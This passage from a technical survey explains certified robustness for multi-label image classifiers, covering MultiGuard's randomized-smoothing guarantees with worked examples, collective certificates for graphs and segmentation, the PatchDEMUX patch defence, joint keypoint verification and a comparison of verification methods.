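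Let $T$ be the set of true labels. The goal is to find the largest $e$ such that at least $e$ labels from $T$ remain in the output under every perturbation of $\ell_2$ size up to $R$. Jia and colleagues call this number the certified intersection size.

### Assuming that the guarantee fails

The proof starts from the opposite of what it wants to show. Suppose that for some permitted $\delta$, fewer than $e$ true labels are in the output. Then at least $|T| - e + 1$ true labels are missing, and at least $s = k - e + 1$ wrong labels have taken places in the output. Let $p_i^*$ be the label probability at $x + \delta$. Since the output holds the $k$ highest probabilities, every wrong label inside has a $p^*$ at least as high as every true label outside. In particular,

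$$\max_{\text{missing true labels}} p_i^* \;\le\; \min_{\text{wrong labels inside}} p_j^*.$$

If a verifier shows that this inequality is impossible for every permitted $\delta$, then by contraposition at least $e$ true labels always remain, so the guarantee holds. This reduces a claim about sets of labels to a comparison of two numbers.

The certificate must cover every choice of missing true labels and entering wrong labels, so the verifier checks the choice that is easiest for the attacker. It sorts the true labels $a_1, a_2, \dots$ by their lower bounds $\underline{p}$ and the wrong labels $b_1, b_2, \dots$ by their upper bounds $\overline{p}$, both from highest to lowest. The easiest true labels to remove are then $a_e and those after it, and the easiest wrong labels to bring in are $b_1$ to $b_s$.

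### Bounding labels alone and in groups

The half-space argument bounds how far a perturbation of size $R$ can lower or raise any one probability. Define

$$D(q) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right), \qquad U(q) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

A true label with $p_i \ge \underline{p_i}$ keeps a probability of at least $D(\underline{p_i})$, and a wrong label with $p_j \le \overline{p_j}$ reaches at most $U(\overline{p_j})$. These bounds are the individual terms in MultiGuard's condition.

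The joint terms come from a generalised Neyman-Pearson lemma. For any group of labels, the base network returns at most $k'$ of them for a noisy copy, so dividing the number returned by $k'$ gives a fraction between 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues prove that the average of this fraction obeys the same half-space bound as a single yes-or-no answer. Equivalently, one of the $k'$ returned labels can be drawn at random and checked for membership in the group, which is a yes-or-no question with random answers.

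Suppose a group of $u$ true labels has probabilities that add up to at least $P$. After the perturbation, they still add up to at least $k' D(P/k')$. The highest of the $u$ probabilities is at least their average, so some label in the group has a probability of at least

$$\frac{k'}{u}\, D\!\left(\frac{P}{k'}\right).$$

For a group of $v$ wrong labels whose probabilities add up to at most $Q$, the lowest is likewise at most $\frac{k'}{v}\,U(Q/k')$.

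Putting both kinds of term together, MultiGuard guarantees at least $e$ true labels if

$$\max\left\{ D(\underline{p}_{a_e}),\; \max_{1 \le u \le |T|-e+1} \frac{k'}{u} D\!\left(\frac{1}{k'}\sum_{l=e}^{e+u-1} \underline{p}_{a_l}\right)\right\}$$

$$>\; \min\left\{ U(\overline{p}_{b_s}),\; \min_{1 \le v \le s} \frac{k'}{v} U\!\left(\frac{1}{k'}\sum_{l=s-v+1}^{s} \overline{p}_{b_l}\right)\right\}.$$

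The certified intersection size is the largest $e$ that satisfies this condition, or 0 if none does. Raising $e$ can only lower the left side and raise the right side, so a binary search finds it. With one true label and $k' = 1$, the condition reduces to the radius of Jia, Cao and colleagues. If $k = 1$ as well, it reduces to the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

### A worked case

In this example, $k' = 1$, $k = 2$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.45$, so $R/\sigma = 0.9$. The image's two true labels have lower bounds of 0.45 and 0.35. The two strongest wrong labels have upper bounds of 0.15 and 0.05.

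For $e = 1$ to fail, both true labels must be missing, so wrong labels must fill both places in the output. The weaker of them starts at 0.05 and can reach at most

$$U(0.05) = \Phi(-1.645 + 0.9) = 0.228.$$

The joint term for the two wrong labels is $\frac{1}{2}U(0.20) = 0.262$, which is higher and doesn't help, so the true labels have to exceed 0.228.

- Individually, the stronger true label keeps at least $D(0.45) = \Phi(-0.126 - 0.9) = 0.153$, which is too low.
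- Jointly, the two true labels start with at least 0.80 of the votes and keep at least $D(0.80) = \Phi(0.842 - 0.9) = 0.477$. One of them must have at least half of that, or 0.238, which is enough.

At least one true label therefore remains, although the certificate doesn't identify which. For $e = 2$, the lower bound for the weaker true label would have to exceed the upper bound for the stronger wrong one. These bounds are $D(0.35) = 0.099$ and $U(0.15) = 0.446$, so MultiGuard cannot guarantee that both true labels remain.

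The same numbers give the largest radius for each guarantee. The row for the earlier top-$k$ method treats all four bounds as exact probabilities.

| Guarantee | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| Both true labels remain | 0.163 |
| At least one remains, earlier top-$k$ method | 0.228 |
| At least one remains, MultiGuard's individual terms | 0.380 |
| At least one remains, with joint terms | 0.460 |

The earlier method reaches only 0.228 because it must guarantee that a particular label stays in the predicted set. The stronger true label can drop out if the other true label and the wrong label at 0.15 both overtake it. MultiGuard guarantees only that at least one true label stays. For both to drop out, the wrong label at 0.05 would have to enter the set as well.

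The joint term on the right side matters when several wrong labels are about equally strong. If the two wrong labels had upper bounds of 0.10 each instead of 0.15 and 0.05, the individual term would allow each to reach 0.351 at $R = 0.45$, but the joint term shows that they can't both exceed 0.262. This would raise the largest radius at which one label is guaranteed from 0.348 to 0.421.

### From noisy copies to a certified count

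To compute the certificate in practice, MultiGuard draws $n$ noisy copies, runs the base network on each and counts the number $n_i$ of copies for which label $i$ is among the $k'$ returned. It then computes Clopper-Pearson bounds with an error probability of $\alpha/c$ for each of the $c$ labels:

$$\underline{p_i} = \mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{c};\, n_i,\, n - n_i + 1\right), \qquad \overline{p_j} = \mathrm{Beta}\!\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{c};\, n_j + 1,\, n - n_j\right).$$

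$\mathrm{Beta}(q; r, s)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $r$ and $s$ has probability $q$. By the Bonferroni correction, all the bounds hold simultaneously with confidence $1 - \alpha$. With 20 labels and $\alpha = 0.001$, a label that appears in 450 of 1,000 copies gets a lower bound of about 0.39. If it appears in 45,000 of 100,000 copies, the bound is about 0.444.

The upper bound above is the standard one, which Jia, Cao and colleagues also use. *MultiGuard* repeats the lower bound's parameters, $n_j$ and $n - n_j + 1$, in its upper bound, apparently a misprint. For a label that never appears, these would give an upper bound of zero, which no finite sample can justify. With 1,000 copies and 20 labels, the correct upper bound for such a label is 0.0099.

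Adding up many upper bounds can overstate the combined probability of the wrong labels. MultiGuard therefore also uses the fact that all label probabilities add up to $k'$, so a group of wrong labels can have at most $k'$ minus the sum of the true labels' lower bounds. It keeps the smaller of the two bounds, then runs the binary search for $e$. The same counts can be reused for every radius, so computing guarantees at more radii takes no further forward passes.

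This algorithm certifies a test image but does not produce a prediction for a user. The $k$ labels with the most votes in a finite sample may not be the smoothed classifier's true top $k$. Jia, Cao and colleagues handle this in the single-label case by testing whether each of these labels has significantly more votes than the next, and abstaining otherwise.

### Results on VOC 2007

Jia and colleagues tested MultiGuard on 500 random images from each of three photo datasets. For VOC 2007, which has 20 labels, they used $k' = 1$, $k = 3$, $\sigma = 0.5$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. The table gives the guaranteed minimum precision, recall and F1 (called certified precision, recall and F1) at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

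| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier top-$k$ method, label by label | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without joint terms | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

The output always has three labels, so a precision of 31.3% means that an average of 0.94 true labels per image are guaranteed to remain, compared with 0.73 for the earlier method. Most of these images evidently have only one or two true labels, because 0.94 guaranteed labels give a recall of two-thirds.

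MultiGuard's gain comes from the joint terms. Without them, it does slightly worse than the earlier method, which pools the rival labels. With $k' = 1$, the true labels in an image share the votes, so each may look weak alone even when together they hold a large majority. MultiGuard also beat the earlier method on MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, a collection with 81 labels.

### Choosing the numbers of labels and the noise

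A larger $k'$ gives the base network more chances to return every true label. In the experiments, this improved all three measures when there was no attack, but the guarantees fell faster as the radius grew. The joint term explains the faster fall. In the worked case, two labels with a total probability of 0.80 had a joint bound of 0.238 when $k' = 1$. With $k' = 2$ and the same total, the bound would be only 0.124, because the two labels would hold 40% of the available votes instead of 80%. In practice, a larger $k'$ also raises the probabilities, so the best $k'$ depends on the radius.

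With a larger $k$, more wrong labels have to enter the output before a true label is pushed out, so certified recall rises with $k$ at every radius. Precision without an attack falls because the output contains more wrong labels, but certified precision declines more slowly as the radius grows.

The noise level has a similar trade-off. A perturbation's effect depends on $R/\sigma$, so doubling $\sigma$ would double the radius if the vote shares stayed the same, but they usually change because stronger noise hides more of the image. On VOC 2007, more noise lowered all three measures without an attack and raised them at large radii. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* cites several negative results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed classifiers.

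Image resolution affects this trade-off. Cohen and colleagues note that a high-resolution image stays recognisable under more noise per pixel than a low-resolution one, which allows a larger $\sigma$. In multi-label images, the smallest objects probably limit $\sigma$. A bird that covers a few dozen pixels may vanish under noise that leaves a bus easy to recognise. If each label gets a separate vote, the smoothed classifier could then certify that the bird is absent.

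Using more samples or a larger $\alpha$, which means lower confidence, tightens the probability bounds. Jia and colleagues found that the results hardly changed once $n$ was large enough or $\alpha$ small enough. Their 1,000 samples would take about one second at the speed Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet. This is a hundredth of the earlier sample size, and it is enough because the radii of interest are only about one standard deviation of the noise. Radii of three or four standard deviations need far more samples.

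### Training with noise

The theorems hold for any base network, but one trained in the ordinary way usually gives poor certificates. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always moves an image far from the original, so noisy photographs are unlike anything in the training data. The network's votes on them may then be nearly useless, which makes the certified radius small or zero.

Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base network on images with noise of the same level $\sigma$. Jia and colleagues do the same for multi-label networks, adding fresh noise to every batch, and report a substantial improvement on all three collections. The 2022 overview describes a later single-label method that combines noise with adversarial training and gave the largest certified $\ell_2$ radii of its time.

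Training on noise does not remove the label imbalance that could also trouble certified training with bounds. Jia and colleagues use an asymmetric loss to correct for it. If the network gives an absent label a probability $q$, the loss is

$$-\max(q - 0.05,\, 0)^4 \,\log\big(1 - \max(q - 0.05,\, 0)\big).$$

This loss is zero for $q$ up to 0.05 and about 0.0000003 at $q = 0.1$, where the ordinary loss is 0.105. Present labels keep the ordinary loss $-\log q$. The network therefore learns little from absent labels that it already scores low, and more from the few present labels.

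Training with noise constrains a network less than training for provable bounds. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothed networks with the largest network that Wong and colleagues had released for their relaxation-based method. A smoothed network of the same small design certified more images than Wong's at all but the smallest radii, and a smoothed 110-layer network did so at every radius. However, Wong's guarantees are deterministic, whereas those from smoothing hold with high probability.

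### Later work

Most recent improvements concern classifiers that pick a single class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a Lipschitz constant of the base classifier, rather than treating it as a black box, to derive a new certified radius. It also groups classes to get tighter confidence intervals. The tighter intervals might also work in MultiGuard, whose condition can be used with any valid bounds on the label probabilities. A multi-label version of the new radius would need its own proof.

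Recent work, such as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), also tries to speed up certification by reducing the computation spent on sampling. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) studies classifiers that discard some noisy copies before the vote. Its certificate has the same form as that of Cohen and colleagues, but it uses the probability that a copy both passes the filter and gets a given label. The vote shares among the remaining copies are not enough, because a perturbation can also change which copies pass the filter.

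Researchers have also applied smoothing to models that don't output labels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a classifier that sorts generated responses into categories such as harmful and harmless. Smoothing then certifies the category instead of the exact text. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) draws on MultiGuard's multi-label smoothing to certify image watermarks.

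In 2025, Jacob and colleagues returned to treating multi-label image classification as separate yes-or-no problems, to defend against patch attacks. Their framework, PatchDEMUX, can use any certified single-label patch defence, and they chose one that masks parts of the image instead of adding noise. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 85.3% on clean MS-COCO images and at least 44.9% under any patch attack of the tested size. On VOC 2007, the figures were 92.6% and 56.0%.

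These results can't be ranked against MultiGuard's because the permitted perturbations differ too much. A patch that covers 2% of a 224 by 224 colour image can have an $\ell_2$ norm of about 55, far beyond any radius that smoothing has certified. MultiGuard covers small changes spread over the whole image, which patch defences don't cover.

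## Counting the labels that one perturbation can change together

Counting the labels that lack a certificate often overstates the number of possible errors, because the attacker must submit a single input and may be unable to change all of those labels with it. A collective certificate bounds how many labels one perturbation can change at once.

The three-label network shows the difference at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5. Label A can fail at a distance of 1.414 and label B at 0.224, so neither has a certificate at 1.5, and certifying each label separately allows for two errors. But A fails when the inputs fall, while B fails when $x_2$ rises relative to $x_1$. The nearest point where both reach their thresholds is $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a distance of 1.581. Within a radius of 1.5, an attacker can therefore change A or B but not both.

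| Input | Distance from (2, 1) | Predicted set | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.88, 1.24) | 0.27 | A, B, C | B |
| (1, 0) | 1.41 | C | A |
| (0.48, 0.51) | 1.60 | B, C | A and B |

In symbols, the two ways of counting unchanged labels differ only in where the minimum stands:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_i \mathbf{1}[m_i(\delta) > 0] \;\;\ge\;\; \sum_i \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[m_i(\delta) > 0].$$

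Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The left side uses one perturbation for all labels, while the right side lets the attacker pick a different one for each label, which no real attacker can do. At a radius of 1.5, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.

### Proving that two labels cannot fail together

If A and B both fail at some point, neither signed margin is positive there, so no sum of the two with positive weights can be positive either. To rule out a joint failure, it is enough to find weights for which the sum stays positive throughout the neighbourhood. In the example, weights of 7 and 2 give

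$$7m_A + 2m_B = 9a_1 + \tfrac34 a_2 - 6 \;\ge\; 9x_1 + 3x_2 - 6.$$

The right side equals 15 at the input $(2, 1)$ and falls by at most $\sqrt{90} \approx 9.49$ per unit of distance, so it stays positive at distances below $15/\sqrt{90} \approx 1.581$, the exact distance to joint failure.

A verifier that uses linear bounds can bound such a sum by adding one row to its batch of margins. If ten labels lack certificates, there are 45 pairs to check. After these checks, the number of errors is at most the size of the largest group of uncertified labels that contains no excluded pair.

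Weighted sums can miss a true guarantee. Suppose one perturbation gives two labels margins of −1 and 1, and another gives them 1 and −1. No choice of weights makes both sums positive, even if the labels never fail together. An exact solver avoids this by adding a binary variable $t_i$ for each label to the usual MILP encoding:

$$\max \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_i(\delta) \le M_i\,(1 - t_i), \qquad t_i \in \{0, 1\},$$

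where $M_i$ is an upper bound on the margin. Setting $t_i = 1$ forces label $i$ to fail, so the maximum is the largest number of labels that one perturbation can change. This is a single query, but it can be much harder than a query about one label.

### Radii alone are not enough

A collective certificate computed only from a list of certified radii gains nothing over the list itself. If all we know is that label A holds up to 1.414 and label B up to 0.224, then any perturbation of size 1.5 exceeds both radii, and we can't rule out that it changes both labels.

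*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the collective count equals the separate count for any set of certificates that are balls in the same norm. This is because a single perturbation of the full permitted size lies outside every ball with a smaller radius. The weighted sum above improves on separate counting because it also uses the directions in which A and B fail. Any such improvement needs some extra information of this kind.

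### Outputs that depend on separate parts of the input

The first collective certificate took its extra information from locality. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023, dating from 2021) considers networks that label every node of a graph. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a scientific paper with yes-or-no attributes, each edge is a citation, and the network assigns every paper a research field. A two-layer graph network labels each node using only the attributes of nodes within two links, which make up that node's receptive field.

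The attacker may change $r$ attributes in the whole graph. Let $p_n$ be the smallest number of changes for which node $n$ has no certificate, according to any existing single-node method. The collective certificate finds the most damaging way to spend the budget:

$$\min_{b,\,t} \; N - \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in F_n} b_j \ge p_n t_n, \qquad \sum_j b_j \le r.$$

$N$ is the number of nodes, $b_j$ the number of changes at node $j$, and $F_n$ the receptive field of node $n$. The variable $t_n$ can be 1 only if the number of changes inside $F_n$ exceeds the node's certificate. The minimum is the number of nodes that keep their labels under any attack.

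Suppose three nodes have receptive fields that do not overlap, each node's certificate fails at four changes, and the attacker can make six. If we check each node separately, none is certified. But changing one node's label takes at least four changes, which leaves at most two for the others, so at least two nodes keep their labels. If the three fields were identical, the same four changes could change all three labels, and the separate count would be right.

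For large graphs, the integer program takes too long, so in practice Schuchardt and colleagues let $b$ and $t$ take fractional values. This can only help the attacker, so the result is still sound. In the example, allowing fractional values raises the bound to 1.5 broken nodes, but the true number is whole, so it is still at most one.

The gains on graphs were large. On Citeseer, a graph of 2,110 papers, the average certifiable radius for deleted attributes rose from 7.18 to 351.73 when the single-node certificates came from randomized smoothing. The linear program took 0.29 seconds. With deterministic certificates based on convex relaxation, the average radius for added attributes rose from 17.12 to 971.36.

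A small share of nodes that stay certified at very large budgets can raise these averages a lot, because the averages weight each budget by the share of nodes still certified at it. Also, 352 deletions across 2,110 papers is only one for every six papers. On another citation graph, Cora-ML, separate counting could certify half of the nodes for up to 6 deletions, and the collective method for up to 39. That is still a big improvement, but much smaller than a factor of 49.

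The method also fails if the attacker can extend the receptive fields. An attacker who can add edges can bring any node within two edges of any other, so every receptive field has to include the whole graph. Schuchardt and colleagues state that without locality, the certificate is no better than the separate count.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the idea of one shared budget to another kind of attack, tampering with training data. It bounds the fraction of test inputs on which the model stays correct when the attacker has a single budget for all of them.

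### Different noise for different outputs

Most networks are not strictly local. An image segmentation network, which labels every pixel, may in principle use the whole photograph for each pixel but rely mostly on what is nearby. Localized randomized smoothing is meant for such networks. It smooths each output with its own noise, weak in the regions that matter most for that output and strong elsewhere. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_d^{(n)}$ at input entry $d$, output $n$ keeps its label if

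$$\sum_d \frac{\delta_d^2}{\big(\sigma_d^{(n)}\big)^2} \;<\; \big(\Phi^{-1}(p_n)\big)^2,$$

where $p_n$ is now the vote share of the predicted label. With equal noise everywhere, this is the familiar ball of radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_n)$. With unequal noise it is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions to which the output is sensitive. Ellipsoids that point in different directions can be combined with a gain, unlike balls.

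Take an image with two halves and one output for each. Each output has noise of 0.25 on its own half and 1.0 on the other, and about 97.7% of the votes, so $\Phi^{-1}(p_n) = 2$. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the squared size of the perturbation on each half. The certificates fail when

$$16b_1 + b_2 \ge 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_1 + 16b_2 \ge 4$$

respectively. An attacker can exceed either one with a perturbation of size 0.5, spent entirely on that output's half. Exceeding both takes at least $\sqrt{8/17} = 0.686$. Between those sizes, at least one output keeps its label. If both outputs used noise of 0.25 everywhere and had the same votes, both certificates would end at 0.5.

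The full method solves a mixed-integer program of the same form as the one for graphs, with squared changes instead of counted bits. The outputs share noise patterns to keep the program small. Schuchardt and colleagues divided each Pascal VOC photograph into 15 cells, with one noise pattern for all the pixels in a cell.

At one setting, their method gave an average certified radius of 0.25, compared with 0.24 for uniform noise. Segmentation quality, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, was 6.1 percentage points higher. At another setting, counting the new certificates separately gave no guarantees beyond a radius of 0.45, but solving the collective program extended the guarantees to 1.15.

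However, the localized method needs a separate set of noisy images for each of its 15 noise patterns. The comparison above used 10,240 noisy copies per pattern, so the localized method ran the network on 153,600 images and the uniform one on 10,240. When both methods could use 153,600 images, uniform noise did better over most of the range, and localized noise was better only for some of the more accurate models. On Citeseer, the localized method did better even with the same total number of samples, probably because graph networks are inherently more local.

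### Labels that describe the whole image

Little of this applies to a classifier that returns "person", "dog" and "car" for a photograph. These labels have no fixed receptive fields, since a dog may appear anywhere and the network may use the grass behind it as evidence. The graph method would have to assign the whole image to every label, which reduces it to the separate count. A smoothed classifier that votes separately on each label under the same noise also reduces to the separate count, because each of its certificates is a ball.

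Localized smoothing can be applied to any network, but it needs noise patterns that suit the labels, and no fixed pattern suits "dog" if dogs can be anywhere in the photograph. If the pattern were chosen after locating the dog, the attacker could influence the noise, and the proof relies on the noise being the same before and after the perturbation. Label-specific patterns also require more computation. With 1,000 copies for each of 20 patterns, one photograph would take 20,000 forward passes instead of 1,000. Neither paper tests image-level labels.

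For these labels, the extra information must come from somewhere else. A deterministic verifier can use the directions in which the margins fall, as in the three-label network. MultiGuard's joint terms use the fixed number of votes that labels share. A limit on where the attacker may act can also provide the information.

### One patch at a time

A patch attacker can change only one small region of the image, even when the labels depend on more of it. PatchDEMUX, the defence from Jacob and colleagues, protects each label separately with a masking defence called PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser places its masks so that any patch up to the assumed size fits entirely behind at least one of them.

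With the default of 36 masks, the defended classifier decides whether a label is present as follows:

1. It runs the network on 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the copies give the same answer, it returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave the minority answer and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all of these copies give the minority answer too, it returns that answer.
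3. If no minority mask passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

A label receives a certificate if the network predicts it correctly on the clean image under every pair of masks. This requires checking 666 masked images, 36 with a single mask and 630 with two. The check needs the true label, so it works only on a test set.

The check is enough because one of the masks covers the whole patch. The image with this mask is identical to the clean photograph with the same mask, so every second mask gives the correct answer. If the correct answer is in the minority, the covering mask therefore passes the test in step 2. A wrong minority answer can never pass, because one of the second masks is the covering mask, and that copy gives the correct answer. This argument holds whatever the patch contains.

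The argument doesn't use the network's weights or activation functions, so the method applies to ReLU networks and others. The main experiments use a vision transformer, a network built on attention layers.

### The worst place for a patch

Counting the labels without certificates again overestimates how many labels a single patch can change, because the patch can't be in two places at once. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a photograph with a dog, a bicycle and people, in which none of the three labels has a certificate. The dog and bicycle labels are vulnerable to a patch at the bottom left, and the people label is vulnerable to a patch near the top.

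| Patch position | Dog | Bicycle | People | Possible misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Safe | 2 |
| Near the top | Safe | Safe | Vulnerable | 1 |

Separate counting guarantees none of the three labels. Location-aware counting finds that the patch can remove at most two labels from any single position, so it guarantees that at least one remains. This raises certified recall for this image from 0 to 1/3.

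The method finds the vulnerable positions from the pairs of masks it has already checked, so it needs no further runs of the network. If a label fails under a pair, the method marks both masks as vulnerable for that label. It then counts how many labels each mask is marked for and takes the highest count. The method works only for a single patch, since an attacker with two patches could cover both positions in the table.

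Jacob and colleagues tested the defence on about 41,000 images from MS-COCO, with a patch covering about 2% of each image. At the transformer's input size of 384 by 384 pixels, the patch is a square with sides of about 54 pixels. All values in the table are percentages.

| Setting | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 75% recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean images | 99.704 | 96.141 | 91.146 |
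| Defended, clean images | 99.223 | 87.764 | 85.276 |
| Certified, labels counted separately | 50.950 | 22.662 | 41.763 |
| Certified, location-aware | 56.038 | 26.375 | 44.902 |

The defence lowers average precision on clean images by about six points, and location-aware counting raises the guaranteed average precision by about three points. The undefended classifier has no guarantee. With a ResNet in place of the transformer, average precision was lower, at 81.031% for the defended classifier on clean images and 37.544% for the location-aware guarantee. These averages are approximate and cover only recall of 25% and above, so they aren't directly comparable with average precision over the full range of recall.

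Even the location-aware figure is lower than it needs to be, because it combines the worst position for missed labels with the worst position for wrongly added ones, and these may be different positions. The certified average precision is 45.951% against an attacker who aims only to remove labels and 49.474% against one who aims only to add them. Counting both kinds of error at each position would remove this remaining inconsistency.

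On PASCAL VOC, location-aware counting added only about one point, from 54.904% to 56.030%. Jacob and colleagues conclude that it helps most where the separate guarantees are weak. The number of labels in an image probably matters too, since missing one true label can't be traded off against missing another when the image has only one.

Most of the gap between 85% and 45% has other causes. MS-COCO has many small objects, which masks can hide completely. If two masks hide the only bird in a photograph, the network will probably miss it, and "bird" gets no certificate. Larger patches require larger masks, so the guarantee shrinks quickly as the patch grows. When the patch covers 32% of the image, certified average precision is close to zero, although the defended classifier still reaches 69.952% on clean images.

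The defense also slows prediction. The median prediction took 5.7 seconds with 36 masks, compared with 0.03 seconds for the undefended network. Protecting all 80 labels took only about four times as long as protecting one, because the network predicts all the labels from each masked image. With 16 masks, the median time fell to 1.9 seconds and average precision dropped by no more than two points.

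### Keypoints verified jointly

A deterministic method applies the same principle to positions instead of labels. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify a network that locates 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft. Another program uses the keypoints to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. The network produces a heatmap for each keypoint and places the keypoint where the heatmap's value is highest.

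The error that matters is the one in the final position and orientation, and it depends on all the keypoints together. Luo and Liu therefore describe the allowed errors by linear inequalities that each involve several keypoints. In their two-keypoint example, the vertical and horizontal errors of both keypoints must add up to between −1 and 1. The first keypoint may move one pixel up and one pixel left if the second moves one pixel down, because the sum is then −1.

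Earlier methods gave each keypoint its own box of allowed errors. Every combination of errors from these boxes must satisfy the joint inequalities, so the boxes must be very small. In the example, the first keypoint may move one pixel left or right, and the second may not move at all. The boxes exclude many harmless combinations.

The joint method first computes a set that contains every combination of heatmaps the network can produce for the permitted images. The heatmaps share variables, which preserves some of the dependence between them. A MILP solver then searches the set for heatmaps whose peaks violate the joint inequalities. If there are none, the network is robust. If the solver finds some, the answer is "unknown", because the set may contain heatmaps that the network can't produce. The method is therefore sound but not complete.

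The permitted images are mixtures of an original photograph and one to four altered versions, for example with a person or vehicle added. The table shows the share of cases that each method verified. A tolerance of 1.0 allows errors of up to 10 degrees of rotation about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 metres of displacement along the three axes, and other values scale these limits. The test column gives the share of cases in which all 100 random mixtures stayed within the tolerance, an upper bound on the share any verifier can prove.

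| Added objects | Tolerance | Passed the test | Joint proof | Separate proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, beside the aircraft | 1.0 | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| One, beside the aircraft | 0.5 | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| One, beside the aircraft | 0.2 | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| One, beside the aircraft | 0.1 | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Four, overlapping the aircraft | 1.0 | 100% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| Four, overlapping the aircraft | 0.5 | 100% | 46.8% | 0% |

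With one object beside the aircraft and a tolerance of 0.5, the joint method verified nearly every case, while separate proofs verified none. Part of this gain comes from a weaker requirement, since the joint inequalities allow errors that the boxes forbid. The experiments don't separate the effect of the weaker requirement from that of using one shared perturbation. Many cases remain undecided at strict tolerances or with objects in front of the aircraft. Luo and Liu attribute this to the looseness of the computed set.

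The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. The MILP initially has about 94,000 binary variables. Removing pixels that can't be the peak leaves about 50 variables on average with objects beside the aircraft, and roughly 800 to 2,000 with objects in front of it. Average verification times ranged from 9 to 37 seconds in the first case and from 24 to 253 seconds in the second.

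A multi-label version could use the same kind of set for the label scores and search it for a point where more than a chosen number of labels fail. It would need only one binary variable per label, instead of one for every possible peak. Luo and Liu don't test this version, and its guarantees would also depend on how tightly the set encloses the network's true outputs.

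## Choosing a method and checking a reported certificate

### The three labels under every method

The three-label network is small enough to run every method on, so the table directly compares their certified $\ell_2$ radii at the input $(2, 1)$. The smoothing rows use noise with $\sigma = 0.25$, and their radii apply to the smoothed classifier.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision boundary certificate | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
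| Product of layer norms | 0.485 | 0.111 | 0.750 |
| Product of layer norms after rescaling | 1.414 | 0.223 | 3.000 |
| Simplex certificate | 1.000 | 0.223 | 1.000 |
| Intervals | 1.000 | 0.166 | No limit |
| Fast-Lin | 1.409 | 0.223 | 3.236 |
| CROWN | 1.414 | 0.223 | 3.000 |
| Linear bounds with optimised slopes | 1.414 | 0.223 | No limit |
| Exact search | 1.414 | 0.223 | No limit |
| Smoothing, 1,000 copies | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
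| Smoothing, 100,000 copies | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.94 |

The table rounds every radius down. B's true distance is 0.22361, so the usual rounding to 0.224 would slightly overstate the radius. An attacker with a budget of exactly 0.224 can add B to the output.

In every row, label B's radius sets the whole-set radius. Six of the nine deterministic methods give B the same radius, so the simplex certificate would look as good as exact search if only whole-set radii were compared. For label C, the radii from those six methods range from 1.000 to no limit.

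Keeping the larger of the interval and CROWN radii for each label gives the exact radius for all three labels, although no single low-compute method is best for all three.

A network with two hidden units is too small to show how the methods behave at scale. It has only one hidden layer, so errors in the bounds can't build up from layer to layer. Exact search has four activation patterns to consider, compared with about $10^{90}$ for the collision-avoidance networks. The simplex certificate looks better than it usually would because only two faces surround the input. Smoothing looks worse because the other methods can also handle a network this small.

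### What each method guarantees and what it costs

The next table compares the main methods on larger networks. Many of the sizes and times come from single-label experiments.

| Method | Property guaranteed | Perturbation | Proof | Network size reached | Cost per input | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex certificate | Each label keeps its status | Any $\ell_p$ norm | Deterministic | 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.04 s | Nearest face of the activation region |
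| Lipschitz-constrained network | Each label keeps its status | $\ell_2$ | Deterministic | 1 to 2 billion parameters | One forward pass | Scores that change more slowly than the constant allows |
| Linear bounds | Each margin keeps its sign | Any $\ell_p$ norm | Deterministic | 88,500 hidden units | Seconds to minutes | Separate relaxation of each ReLU |
| General complete verifier | Any combination of margins | Mostly $\ell_\infty$ | Deterministic | 138 million parameters | Seconds to hours | None if it finishes |
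| MuLLoC | Which labels can change | A given neighbourhood | Deterministic | Convolutional image classifiers | 23 minutes on average | None if it finishes |
| MultiGuard | At least $e$ true labels stay in the top $k$ | $\ell_2$ | Statistical | No fixed limit | 1,000 forward passes | Worst classifier with the same vote shares |
| PatchDEMUX | Limits on missed and wrongly added labels | One patch | Deterministic | Vision transformer | 666 masked images | Masks that hide small objects |

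The largest size for a complete verifier comes from the VGG16 queries, some of which let only one pixel change.

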